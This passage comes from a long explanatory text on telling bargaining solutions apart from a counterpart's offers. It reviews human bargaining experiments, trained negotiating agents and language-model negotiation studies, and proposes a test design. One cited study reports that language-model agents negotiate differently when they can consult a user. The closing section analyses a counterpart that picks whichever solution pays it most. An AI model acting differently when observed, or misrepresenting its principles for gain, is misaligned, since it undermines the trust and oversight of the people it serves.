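Choices she makes alone are good evidence of how she trades one thing for another, such as Saturdays for extra weekday hours, and can show what her fallback would be. But they reveal only the order of her preferences, which is almost no help in a division of cash, because any florist who likes money prefers 30 euros to 20.

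The baker can also use lotteries to learn the shape of the florist's utility. In the opening example, the florist asked for 20 of the 60 euros, and each of the three solutions explained this with a different utility function. Suppose the baker asks her what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of a fair coin toss for 60 euros or nothing. She would answer 15 euros if she has the square-root utility behind the Nash explanation, 30 if she has the proportional utility behind the egalitarian one, and about 9 if she has the utility behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky one.

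The baker needs to know only this shape to apply the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, since both are invariant to rescaling. To apply the egalitarian solution, he also needs the exchange rate between her gains and his, which he still lacks. If she answers 15, she could be an egalitarian with a square-root utility and a rate that happens to give her 20. But he can now distinguish this case from the Nash solution by changing the total. With 90 euros to share, she would ask for 30 if she followed the Nash solution and about 36 if she were this egalitarian.

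The traders could also bargain over lottery tickets instead of money, with each ticket giving its holder a small chance of a fixed prize. If they care only about expected utility, each trader's utility is proportional to the number of tickets they hold, whatever the prizes are. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still split the tickets equally if the florist's prize doubles, while an egalitarian florist would then ask for fewer tickets. Chiappori and Donni warn that such experiments test expected utility along with the bargaining solution, and that people often violate expected utility. The florist's idea of a fair division also may not depend on her attitude to risk, in which case the lotteries would measure the wrong thing.

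Stated preferences are the easiest of the three to collect, and only they can address the exchange rate directly, since the baker can ask the florist how much she thinks a euro matters to each of them. They are also the easiest to distort. In an example from *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), a participant in a Nash-based allocation raises their true utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting what they want. The baker can use the florist's stated rate as a starting guess, but he should check it against her demands in two games with different hourly profits.

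## What bargaining experiments on people show

The methods so far assume that the florist follows the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, but laboratory experiments give reason to doubt this if she is a person rather than a program. When people can see what each side will earn, they most often agree to equal earnings, even if one side would get more than the other without a deal.

### Dividing 150 hens

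Navarro and Veszteg, whose example of taxed hens appeared earlier, ran the broadest test. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, and asked each to imagine owning a chicken farm. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens. They could chat, make and withdraw proposals, or quit. Every egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how much tax the owner paid and how many hens the owner would get without a deal. Both players could see all of this, and a calculator showed them what each would earn from any division. Most participants played twelve versions of the game, called treatments, with a new partner each time.

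In treatment 2, one player's hens laid one egg each and the other player's laid two. Without a deal, each player would get 30 hens, worth 30 to the first player and 60 to the second. Of the 105 pairs, 92 reached an agreement.

| Rule | Hens (one-egg farm, two-egg farm) | Earnings | Agreements that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 75, 75 | 75, 150 | 15 |
| Egalitarian | 90, 60 | 90, 120 | 5 |
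| Equal division | 100, 50 | 100, 100 | 59 |

This changes how an observer should read the older experiment by Nydegger and Owen, in which all ten pairs who divided chips of unequal value took 40 cents each. Those players had nothing to fall back on, so equal gains and equal earnings gave the same division. The hens had different fallback values, so the two rules gave different divisions, and 59 agreements matched equal earnings while 5 matched equal gains.

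The two experiments agree about most of the axioms. Nydegger and Owen tested thirty pairs under three conditions and found that they respected symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives but not invariance to rescaling. Navarro and Veszteg found the same with far more data. When the two farms were identical, 94 of 105 pairs gave each player the same number of hens. Across all treatments, 86% of pairs reached an agreement and 99% of agreements used every hen, which supports efficiency. A tax on one player's high earnings made no significant difference unless it ruled out the agreement people would otherwise have chosen, which supports independence. When it did, the taxed player earned less, as monotonicity requires. Rescaling had a large effect, where an extra egg per hen reduced a player's share by about 16 hens and an extra egg for each of the partner's hens increased it by about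 20.

Navarro and Veszteg then ranked six rules in two ways, by their average distance from the agreements and by how often an agreement matched them exactly. The table's last column leaves out the two treatments in which both players had equally productive hens and equal fallbacks, because nearly everyone split the hens evenly there, and an even split counts in favor of most of the rules.

| Rule | Average distance | Exact matches | Exact matches in the other ten treatments |
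|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% | 33% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24% | about 10% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% | 14% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% | 5% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 46% | 36% |
| Proportional to fallbacks | 23.0 | 19% | 4% |

A distance of 11.7 means that the rule's prediction was off by about 8 hens for each player. Equal division ranks first by frequency but next to last by distance because it is often exactly right and sometimes far off. Deal-me-out, which departs from equal division only to give a player at least their fallback, does well on both measures.

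The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does worst in the seven treatments that test it most cleanly, where its division differs from those of all five other rules. Only 4 of the 612 agreements in those treatments matched it, partly because its divisions involved awkward numbers, such as 66 and 84 hens, and people prefer round ones. Measured by how close its divisions were to the actual agreements, it did as well as the Nash solution.

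Exact matches may overstate the support for the Nash solution. Navarro and Veszteg set each tax threshold at what the taxed player would earn under that solution, which made the Nash agreement easy to notice. In treatment 4, which had no tax, 1 of 82 agreements matched the Nash solution. Treatment 8 had the same eggs and fallbacks but taxed the poorer player's earnings above the threshold, and 17 of 82 agreements matched. The tax also made equal earnings more expensive to reach, so the threshold may not explain the whole increase.

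The results don't depend on the farm scenario. Another 84 participants divided tokens instead of hens, with no mention of farms or taxes, and behaved in much the same way.

### Agreements that are worse than no agreement

All three solutions give each party at least what they would get without a deal. In 15% of the agreements in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, someone accepted less. Nearly all of these agreements came from the five treatments in which equal earnings would give one player less than their no-deal payoff. In treatment 3, for example, the players would get 60 and 120 without a deal, or 100 each with equal earnings. Just over half of the agreements in that treatment gave someone less than their no-deal payoff.

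People were less willing to do this when it cost more.

| Treatments | Share of fallback that equal division costs the stronger player | Agreements on equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 17% | 32% |
| 4 and 7 | 44% | 19% |
| 8 | 62% | none |

Most of the agreements that left someone below their fallback began with the weaker player, the one with the smaller fallback, proposing equal earnings and refusing to take less. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker player also refused to accept less than the partner, even though some of the proposals they rejected would have paid them more than their fallback.

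An agreement can therefore be better evidence of one player's rule than of the other's. If the florist had the stronger fallback and agreed to equal earnings, she may have been giving in to the baker rather than following equal division. An observer learns more about her rule from her earlier proposals.

### How far fallbacks move an agreement

When two people divide a sum of money and care only about how much they get, all three solutions split the gain over their fallbacks equally. If one person's fallback rises by £1, that person should get 50 pence more and the other 50 pence less. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) add the sizes of these two effects. The total is 1 if people respond fully to fallbacks, as the three solutions predict, and 0 if they split the whole sum equally whatever their fallbacks.

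Their 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, they spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, and each word they completed added 15 pence to their fallback. In some pairs, each person then made one demand, at the same time as the other. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange proposals, without chat. In about a quarter of pairs, one person's fallback exceeded £5, so an equal split would have left that person with less than no agreement would. The table shows the results for pairs that agreed.

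| Procedure | Responsiveness, both fallbacks under half | Responsiveness, one fallback over half | Equal splits, both under half | Equal splits, one over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 0.25 | 0.72 | 54% | 5% |
| Exchange of proposals | 0.68 | 0.87 | 42% | 8% |

Only the 0.87 figure is statistically compatible with full responsiveness. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the low figures for simultaneous demands to the difficulty of coordinating. Two people who can't talk need to guess the same division, and half each is the easiest guess.

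The high figures aren't clear support for the three solutions either. Under deal-me-out, someone with a fallback above half gets exactly that fallback, so an extra pound of it brings them a full extra pound, and the other person's fallback makes no difference. The two effects therefore add up to 1, as they do under the three solutions, and an observer has to look at them separately to tell the rules apart.

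In Game 1 with a baker's fallback of 20, all three solutions gave the florist 20 of the 60. If both fallbacks matter equally and people respond as they did in the experiments, she would get about 23 when the two exchange proposals. She would get between 27 and 28 when they make simultaneous demands, which is closer to an equal split of 30 than to the solutions' 20.

However, these averages may not describe any individual, because a mixture of people who fully respect fallbacks and people who ignore them can produce the same average as a population in which everyone partly respects them. Among the pairs who exchanged proposals and had no fallback above half, 42% split the money equally. If the other 58% had responded fully to their fallbacks, the average would have been about 0.6, not far from the measured 0.68.

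### What bargainers know about each other's payoffs

People can equalise earnings only if they know what both sides earn. Roth and Malouf (1979) tested this by having pairs divide lottery tickets that gave each player a chance to win their own money prize. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets equally. When they knew both prizes and the prizes differed, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Kessler, Huang and Niederle) studies the same issue in the ultimatum game.

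The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predict an equal split of the tickets whether or not the players know each other's prizes. Their apparent success when the prizes are secret is weak evidence for them, because an equal split is also the obvious division for people who can compare only tickets.

The same could happen at the market stall. If the florist doesn't know that the baker earns twice as much per hour, she may ask for half the hours in Game 2 and seem to follow the Nash solution. Once she learns this, she may ask for two thirds of the hours without changing her mind about what is fair. An observer should find out what she knows before treating either demand as evidence of which solution she follows.

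### When equality costs money

In most of these experiments, people could divide the hens, chips or money almost as finely as they liked. Galeotti and colleagues instead gave 112 participants a choice between two or three fixed contracts. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree, and each participant played 22 games. Each game below offered an equal contract and either one unequal contract or two, one in each player's favour. The unequal contracts paid one player 120 and the other 40. The percentages are shares of all pairs, including those that failed to agree.

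| Equal contract | Chosen with two unequal alternatives | Chosen with one unequal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 95% | 93% |
| (70, 70) | 83% | 91% |
| (60, 60) | 79% | 64% |
| (50, 50) | 46% | 32% |
| (40, 40) | 4% | 5% |
| (30, 30) | 7% | 0% |

With two unequal alternatives, the Nash solution predicts a sudden switch between the second and third rows, because 70 × 70 is more than 40 × 120 but 60 × 60 is less. The actual change was only from 83% to 79%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts the equal contract in the top four rows, which is closer to the data but doesn't explain why fewer than half the pairs chose (50, 50).

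People also gave up equality more often as the alternative became more lucrative. When the equal contract paid 50 each and the unequal ones paid 40 to one player, 71% of pairs chose equality if the other player would get 70, 46% if 120, and 36% if 240. Almost nobody chose equality when an unequal contract would give one player more without giving the other less. A candidate rule for human partners should therefore allow for them to abandon equality when the alternative pays enough, as the case of the hens also suggested.

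Defenders of the Nash solution can again object that these tests treat money as utility. Someone who dislikes inequality gets less than 120 in utility from an unequal agreement that pays them 120, so the equal agreement may have the largest product of utilities. Galeotti and colleagues show that either solution could fit the pattern if people's preferences vary enough. For the Nash solution to fit, at least 46% of people would have to dislike inequality, and for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to fit, at least 29% would have to want the other player to earn more.

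This defence does not cover the preference for compromise contracts described earlier, which counts against the Nash solution whatever people's utilities are, as long as the value of a contract depends only on what is in it. The effect is small and only just statistically significant. Across all the games, 40% of pairs chose the equal contract when it had two unequal alternatives and 35% when it had one. Navarro and Veszteg found no such effect. Their taxes changed part of a long range of possible divisions, while Galeotti and colleagues removed one of three contracts, which may have made the compromise much easier to see.

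### Steering groups towards a solution

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether people arrive with a solution or learn one from the people they bargain with. Binmore and colleagues tested this on University of Michigan students, in groups of 12, using the four-cornered frontier described earlier. Each student first played ten practice games against computer opponents, whose demands slowly converged on one of four solutions. The students then played 40 games against each other for lottery tickets, switching partners and roles. In every game, both players named their demands at the same time. Pairs of demands slightly beyond the frontier still had some chance of success.

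The practice led each group to begin the real games near the solution its computer opponents had used, whatever ideas of fairness the students had brought. The table shows how far, in lottery tickets, each group's median demand was from that solution at that point.

| Solution used in practice | Distance in the first real games | Distance in the last real games |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.7 | 2.6 |
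| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarian | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The groups moved because players could earn more by changing their demands slightly. Once a pair reached a point on the frontier where player 1 received between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets, neither player could gain by changing a demand. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements lie in that range, but the egalitarian agreement, at 4.1, and the utilitarian one, at 9.9, do not. By the end, the median player could gain only about a third of a cent per game by making a different demand.

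The five groups that practised the egalitarian solution stopped following it soon after they entered this range. Their final demands averaged about 6.7 and 3.5, almost exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement of 6.8 and 3.4. The groups that practised the Nash solution stayed close to it. Both sets of students came from the same university and played the same game, and the difference between them came from ten rounds of practice. But an observer who saw only the last few games would conclude that one set followed Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other followed Nash.

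Afterwards, the students said what they thought would be a fair amount for each player. What a group had ended up doing explained 73% of the variation in the median answer between groups. A student's own last demand explained only 14% of the variation in individual answers. The groups seem to have developed conventions that their members came to regard as fair, although members still disagreed.

Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that their display may have encouraged this, because it showed players which demand would have earned the most against the group's recent play. But five more groups practised the egalitarian solution without that indicator and moved away from the solution just as much. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, with 40 quick games among the same 12 people. A florist who negotiates once a month would have much less chance to adapt.

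If a person's solution is partly a convention, the florist's trading history is useful evidence of which one she follows. An observer could put more weight on solutions common in her old market than on those common among people in general. Her demands after many rounds with the same partners may not show what she would do with strangers.

### Choosing a rule before bargaining

In a more recent experiment, reported in *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) had 114 students commit to one of three rules before they knew whether it would favour them. The students then earned starting sums by moving sliders on a screen. Each pair's sums went into a shared pot, which grew before the pair divided it. If talks failed, each student got their starting sum back.

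Suppose one student puts in 400, the other puts in 100 and the pot grows to 2,000. Equal division gives each student 1,000. Equal gain gives the first student 1,150 and the second 850, so both end up 750 ahead. Proportional division gives them 1,600 and 400.

Over eight rounds with changing partners, students who met someone with the same rule could accept the division it prescribed or bargain for a different one. Individual students accepted it 74% of the time, but 48% of these pairs bargained, because either student could reject the division. That is close to the 45% expected if each student independently had a 74% chance of accepting.

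The students who abandoned their rule tended to be those it disadvantaged, namely high contributors who had chosen equal division and low contributors who had chosen proportional division. Students were most attached to equal division and least attached to proportional division. A stated principle is therefore evidence of what someone will do, but weaker evidence when following it costs them money.

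Equal gain was the most popular rule, both in the initial choice and in the negotiated outcomes. With the hens, by contrast, equal division was far more popular than equal gain in treatment 2. One possible reason is that the students had earned their starting sums and invested them in the pot, while Navarro and Veszteg's participants got their fallbacks by chance. Earning a fallback can't be the whole explanation, since many of Anbarci and Feltovich's participants also earned theirs and still split the money equally.

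The experiment can't show which of the three bargaining solutions the students followed, because all three match the equal-gain rule here. It does sort people by whether they think fallbacks should count, which an observer needs to know first. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, separated principle from self-interest in another way, by examining both the fairness ideals participants held as impartial spectators and their behaviour in bargaining. They added those ideals to the Nash solution to predict agreements.

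### Revising the list for human partners

If the florist is human and can see both traders' profits, the observer should add equal division to the list and give it a higher starting probability than any of the three solutions. The observer might reasonably start with 50% for equal division, 30% for egalitarian, 15% for Nash and 5% for Kalai–Smorodinsky. The experiments support the order of these probabilities better than their exact values.

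Adding equal division to the list matters most in Game 2, where equal division and the egalitarian solution both prescribe a demand of 20. With these priors, the probability of the egalitarian solution cannot exceed 37.5% in that game, however often the florist demands 20. Without equal division on the list, it would approach 100%.

Giving the baker a fallback of 24, as in the earlier comparison of rules, separates the two in about two interactions when σ is 5. But equal division also pays the florist more in that case, so she might argue for it out of self-interest. The observer gets better evidence by giving the florist the larger fallback instead. If she still proposes equal earnings, she is giving up some of her own money to do so.

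An observer who assigns low priors to Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky can still recognise a florist who follows one of them. Suppose her demands in Game 2 average 15, as both solutions prescribe. If he starts with a combined probability of 20%, he needs three demands to consider these two more likely than the alternatives and nine to reach 95%. Starting from 50%, he would need only three fewer to reach 95%. He has less reason to use the lower prior if she can't see the baker's profits.

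The experiments are much less informative about any particular person. In treatment 2 of the hen experiment, 64% of agreements were equal divisions, but each agreement involved two people. If one player can bring about equal division by insisting on it, 40% of people could produce that figure by insisting every time. If both players have to want equal division, 80% of people would have to want it. Final agreements alone can't show which percentage is closer to the truth. A mixture model of individual offers could narrow the range, but to classify the florist, the observer still has to see her own proposals in several games, preferably with different partners.

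## What trained agents and language models reveal in their offers

An observer can collect far more proposals from an artificial agent than from a person, because a program can play the same game hundreds of times. Stastny and colleagues imagined two companies that each train a negotiating program without consulting the other. If the companies have different ideas of fairness, each program may cooperate well with copies of itself but badly with the other company's.

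### Agents trained on different principles

The researchers trained agents by trial and error in four environments. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player whose coin is taken loses more than the taker gains. The other two environments are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, which can't be used to distinguish Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky because both prescribe a fair coin toss. The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which the players earn the most in total by always stepping onto a shared coin together, but one of them gains more from this than the other. If equality matters too, the player who gains less should sometimes take a coin of its own.

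Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total reward and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. They also list formulas for the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, but they didn't train agents on them.

Agents trained separately still cooperated in the first two environments. In the bargaining problems, their scores fell a little when they had the same principle and sharply when they had different ones. The table gives scores for the new Coin Game, where 1 is the best result possible under one of the principles and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. An agent with both principles can switch between them.

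| First agent | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different principles led to failure in only one assignment of roles, probably because the egalitarian agent gained less from the shared coin in that assignment. It sometimes took its own coin, and its partner punished it for cheating. When the principles were swapped, the agent that gained less asked for nothing extra. The baker's and florist's claims also conflicted only when the florist was the egalitarian.

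The researchers also trained agents with a method that uses no explicit principle, then labelled them by the outcomes they reached. In the new Coin Game, nearly all of these outcomes were close to the egalitarian one, and the researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if their outcomes were slightly nearer the largest total. Agents with different labels cooperated almost as well as agents with the same label, so labels based on such a small difference predicted very little. Knowing an agent's training objective isn't enough to identify its principle either. In the matrix game, some agents trained to maximise the total learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them.

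### Checking for another principle before punishing

The agents with both principles have a list of welfare functions, formulas that score how good an outcome is for the two players together. Each agent picks one function and cooperates according to it. If its partner does something else, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another function on the list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes the partner only if it detects defection instead.

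To make this check, the agent has to know its partner's rewards. It also needs a finite list of principles written in advance, and it may mistake a partner who follows an unlisted principle for a cheat. When Stastny and colleagues used long simulations to estimate how far a partner had deviated, the estimates were so noisy that agents detected defection where there was none. The researchers switched to comparing the immediate rewards of the actual and expected actions.

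A posterior gives the baker a degree of belief in each solution instead of the check's yes or no. Suppose he follows the Nash solution in Game 2 and has only Nash and egalitarian on his list. If the florist demands 20, her demand matches the egalitarian solution exactly, so under the check he reconsiders his own choice at once. With a σ of 5, the likelihoods favour egalitarian over Nash by only 1.6 to 1. If she demands 25, her demand matches neither solution and he punishes her under the check, although the likelihoods now favour egalitarian by 4.5 to 1. With a posterior, he treats her demand as a noisy version of a principle unless his list includes a greedy type.

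An agent that draws at random also makes no use of the partner's past behaviour. With ten functions on the list, it would need ten draws on average to match a fixed partner's function. Stastny and colleagues suggest favouring the functions the partner is more likely to be following, which would require something like a posterior over the functions. They also warn that a partner who never adapts can exploit an agent that does.

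### What language models agree to

Language models negotiate in ordinary text, and their developers haven't given them an explicit bargaining solution to follow. No published study appears to have classified them as following the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution across games where the three give different outcomes. Several studies compare the models' agreements with the Nash solution, but mostly in games where all three give the same outcome.

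In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over the price of goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum acceptable price and the seller had a minimum. Both named a price in each of up to six rounds, and once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The table shows the buyer's share of the possible gain, with each figure based on 80 negotiations.

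| Model | Both know both limits | Buyer doesn't know seller's limit | Seller doesn't know buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

With full information, every model came close to the equal split that the Nash solution prescribes. But as in Game 1, the other two solutions lead to the same price, and so do equal division of the gain and a habit of meeting in the middle.

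When one side lacked information, the shares moved far from half and the uninformed side did better, the opposite of what theory predicts. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time, while informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. The informed agents knew enough to calculate the midpoint exactly, so they would have held out for half if they had been firmly committed to any of the three solutions.

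Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over the quantity and price of a supply contract. When models bargained against themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Payments move profit one for one between the two firms, so all three solutions would give each firm half if both knew the demand for the product. The gap between the companies' models therefore can't come from differences in which of the three solutions they follow. The levels of patience assigned in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares, and patience would matter to a selfish bargainer too.

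*AgenticPay*, a set of 160 negotiation tasks, again has a straight frontier. According to *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude came within a small margin of the frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. Each reached an agreement that was both this close to the frontier and fair about 8% of the time. An agreement counts as fair if the product of the two sides' shares is at least 0.20. On the frontier, that allows any split up to about 72 to 28, so a fair agreement can still be far from the Nash solution.

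Models ask for equal shares only occasionally. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents requested parts of a shared resource for projects with different needs. They asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost half of those rounds ended in an outcome worse than the agents could have reached. When they asked for equal amounts, the agents resembled the trader who always takes half the hours.

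A model's behaviour can also change abruptly between games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents acted alike when their valuations differed slightly, but switched suddenly to selfish play when the difference was large. Each of the three solutions changes gradually with the payoffs, so none predicts this jump. Such an agent could look fair in Game 1 and selfish in Game 2.

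### Why agreements are weak evidence

Bargainers can reach similar results in different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game of trading coloured chips. In the three-colour version, the models captured up to 62% of the possible gain and people captured 59%. But the models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made proposals that were closer to fairness norms and were refused more often.

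In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. The final agreement depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much each side valued the terms. This is evidence against the models following any of the three solutions, which depend only on payoffs. The paper also measured how far each agreement was from the Nash solution. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists distance from the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution among the fairness measures for a long-running competition between negotiating programs. These distances don't show which rule either side followed, because a greedy program and a generous one could reach exactly the Nash agreement without either aiming for it.

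To show that a model follows a solution, an observer has to predict its offers in games not used to classify it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for preferences rather than bargaining solutions. They gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games about shared resources and public goods. From the choices, they simultaneously estimated the weight each model gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, as well as how far ahead it planned, how precisely it chose, how often it repeated itself and how often it chose at random.

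Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Estimates from 15 standard preference tests, which measure concerns such as generosity outside these games, didn't do so consistently. An observer should therefore watch how a model bargains rather than rely on asking it what it considers fair or giving it a simple sharing task.

### Programs that rate a partner's fairness

Some negotiating programs draw conclusions about a partner from its offers. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built one on GPT-4o to divide food, water and firewood between two campers. It rates an offer as fair if the two sides' points differ by at most 4, or if the partner claims no more than half of the most it could get. It rates the partner as generous, neutral or greedy depending on whether the partner's claim has fallen, stayed the same or risen since the previous offer. When it then looks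 for a counteroffer, it gives the partner's points more weight if the partner has been generous.

This fairness rating can't tell the three solutions apart. In Game 2, a florist who demands 15 claims half of her best payoff, and one who demands 20 leaves both traders with equal payoffs. The program would rate both demands as fair.

With the method, the program earned 24.31 points per agreement, compared with 20.75 without it, but it walked away from 16% of negotiations instead of 4%. Across all negotiations, its average rose only from 20.12 to 21.22, while its partner's fell from 16.36 to 12.98. The comparison covers the whole method, including the search for counteroffers and the choice of tactics, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

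The program walked away 35% of the time when its partners were instructed to be fair. Kwon and colleagues explain that these partners held strictly to what they saw as a fair deal. The program leaves after three turns without a concession, a rule that doesn't distinguish principled partners from stubborn ones. Stastny and colleagues designed their check to avoid a similar mistake.

Recognising a counterpart's priorities doesn't guarantee a better deal. Cosentino and colleagues gave some models a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and the models identified them correctly and early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the seller's result got worse and the buyer's improved.

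In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated a model's ability to infer its partner's hidden attributes from its ability to negotiate once it has that information. They tested 13 models against a simulated partner with a hidden price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In one condition, the model had to infer these from prices and messages. In the second, it received the correct posterior, and in the third, the true values. The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the model would gain from better inference. The same design could test how well a model recognises the bargaining solution its partner follows if that solution replaced stance as a hidden attribute.

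### How models differ from people as counterparts

A few lines of text can change how a language model bargains. The personas in Abels and colleagues' experiment shifted the models' broad priorities, though not always as intended. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gave agents opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts before they discussed how to allocate resources. The observer therefore classifies a model together with its instructions, and the result may not hold when the same model works for someone else under different instructions.

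A prompt can change a model's offers without mentioning fairness. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In some, the model could consult a simulated user during the talks, and in others it had only a written description of the user's preferences. Being able to consult the user made opening offers 0.3 standard deviations more aggressive on average, although the payoffs were the same, but it made them less aggressive in one game. An observer could mistake such a change in how much a model pads its opening offers for a change in the bargaining solution it follows.

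Noise also works differently in language models because operators can set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Qian and colleagues used a middle setting because a lower one risked producing the same few trades repeatedly and a higher one risked invalid trades. At the lowest setting, a model might demand 17 a hundred times in a row. An observer who treated these demands as independent would conclude that the noise was zero and become certain of a solution based on one answer. Noise varies between models too. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found more scatter in the decisions of smaller open models.

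Trials with language models are easy to repeat. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports 100 trials of each model in each of several sharing games. But answers to the same prompt share any bias that its wording introduces. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred answers to one wording provide about as much information as nine independent answers. Ten answers to each of ten wordings provide as much as about 53, provided that the wordings' biases are unrelated.

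### A test with Games 2, 3 and 5

These three games are enough to separate the solutions, and two small additions guard against padded or habitual demands. The model should play Game 2 in both roles, then once more as player 2 with player 1's fallback set to 24. In Games 3 and 5, it should take the role in which no solution gives it the most it could get. It would then make the following demands.

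| Game and role | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Half the hours | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, player 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Game 2, player 2 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Game 3, player 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Game 5, player 2 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Game 2 with fallback, player 2 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Only the last row distinguishes halving the hours from the Nash solution, and equal division from the egalitarian solution. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) examine whether models have a similar habit of settling for even splits when better trades exist.

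The prompt should state what both traders earn and what each gets without a deal. It should describe an everyday situation without terms from bargaining theory, because a model that recognises a textbook problem may repeat the textbook's answer. Each proposal should come from a new conversation and specify both traders' hours. In half of the conversations, the other trader should be unable to refuse. A purely selfish model would take everything in those conversations, while a model that follows a bargaining solution would propose the same division whether or not the other trader could refuse.

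With a σ of 5, about five independent demands per row would usually be enough to distinguish the rules that row is meant to separate. Collecting a hundred per row, spread over ten wordings, would allow for correlated errors and make it possible to check whether the wording changes the result. That would require 500 negotiations per model, about a twentieth of the number that Liang and Xu ran.

The observer should classify the model from Games 2 and 3 before looking at Game 5. If the model demands 15 as player 2 in Game 2 and 30 as player 1 in Game 3, its demands fit the Nash solution, which predicts a demand of 15 in Game 5. If it demands 20 in Game 5 instead, none of the three solutions explains its behaviour in all three games.

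## Counterparts that hide, choose or change their solution

So far, the florist has made her offers without trying to influence what the baker concludes from them. If she knows that he will accommodate whatever solution he thinks she follows, she has a reason to act as if she follows the one that gives her the most. In Game 2, the egalitarian solution gives her 20 and the other two give her 15, so she may be demanding 20 only because she prefers it to 15.

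### A florist who picks whichever solution pays most

Suppose the florist believes in none of the three solutions and always invokes whichever one gives her the most in the current game. She can then support every demand with an established theorem.

| Game | Self-serving, player 2 | Egalitarian, player 2 | Self-serving, player 1 | Egalitarian, player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
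| 3 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

As player 2, she makes the same demands as an egalitarian in all four games. If the baker starts by giving her actual rule and the egalitarian one equal probabilities, they will still be equal after a hundred negotiations with her as player 2. When she is player 1, the demands the two rules predict differ by at least 10 in every game, so with a σ of 5 he needs only one or two of her demands in that role to tell the rules apart. If he sees her only as player 1, he could mistake her for a Kalai–Smorodinsky follower, because she makes the same demands as one in Games 2, 3 and 4.

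The baker can also add up the hours the florist claims in the two roles of the same game. A sincere follower of any efficient solution claims 60 in total, because she claims in each role what she leaves for that role when she plays the other. The self-serving florist claims 76 in Game 4 and 70 in each of the other games.

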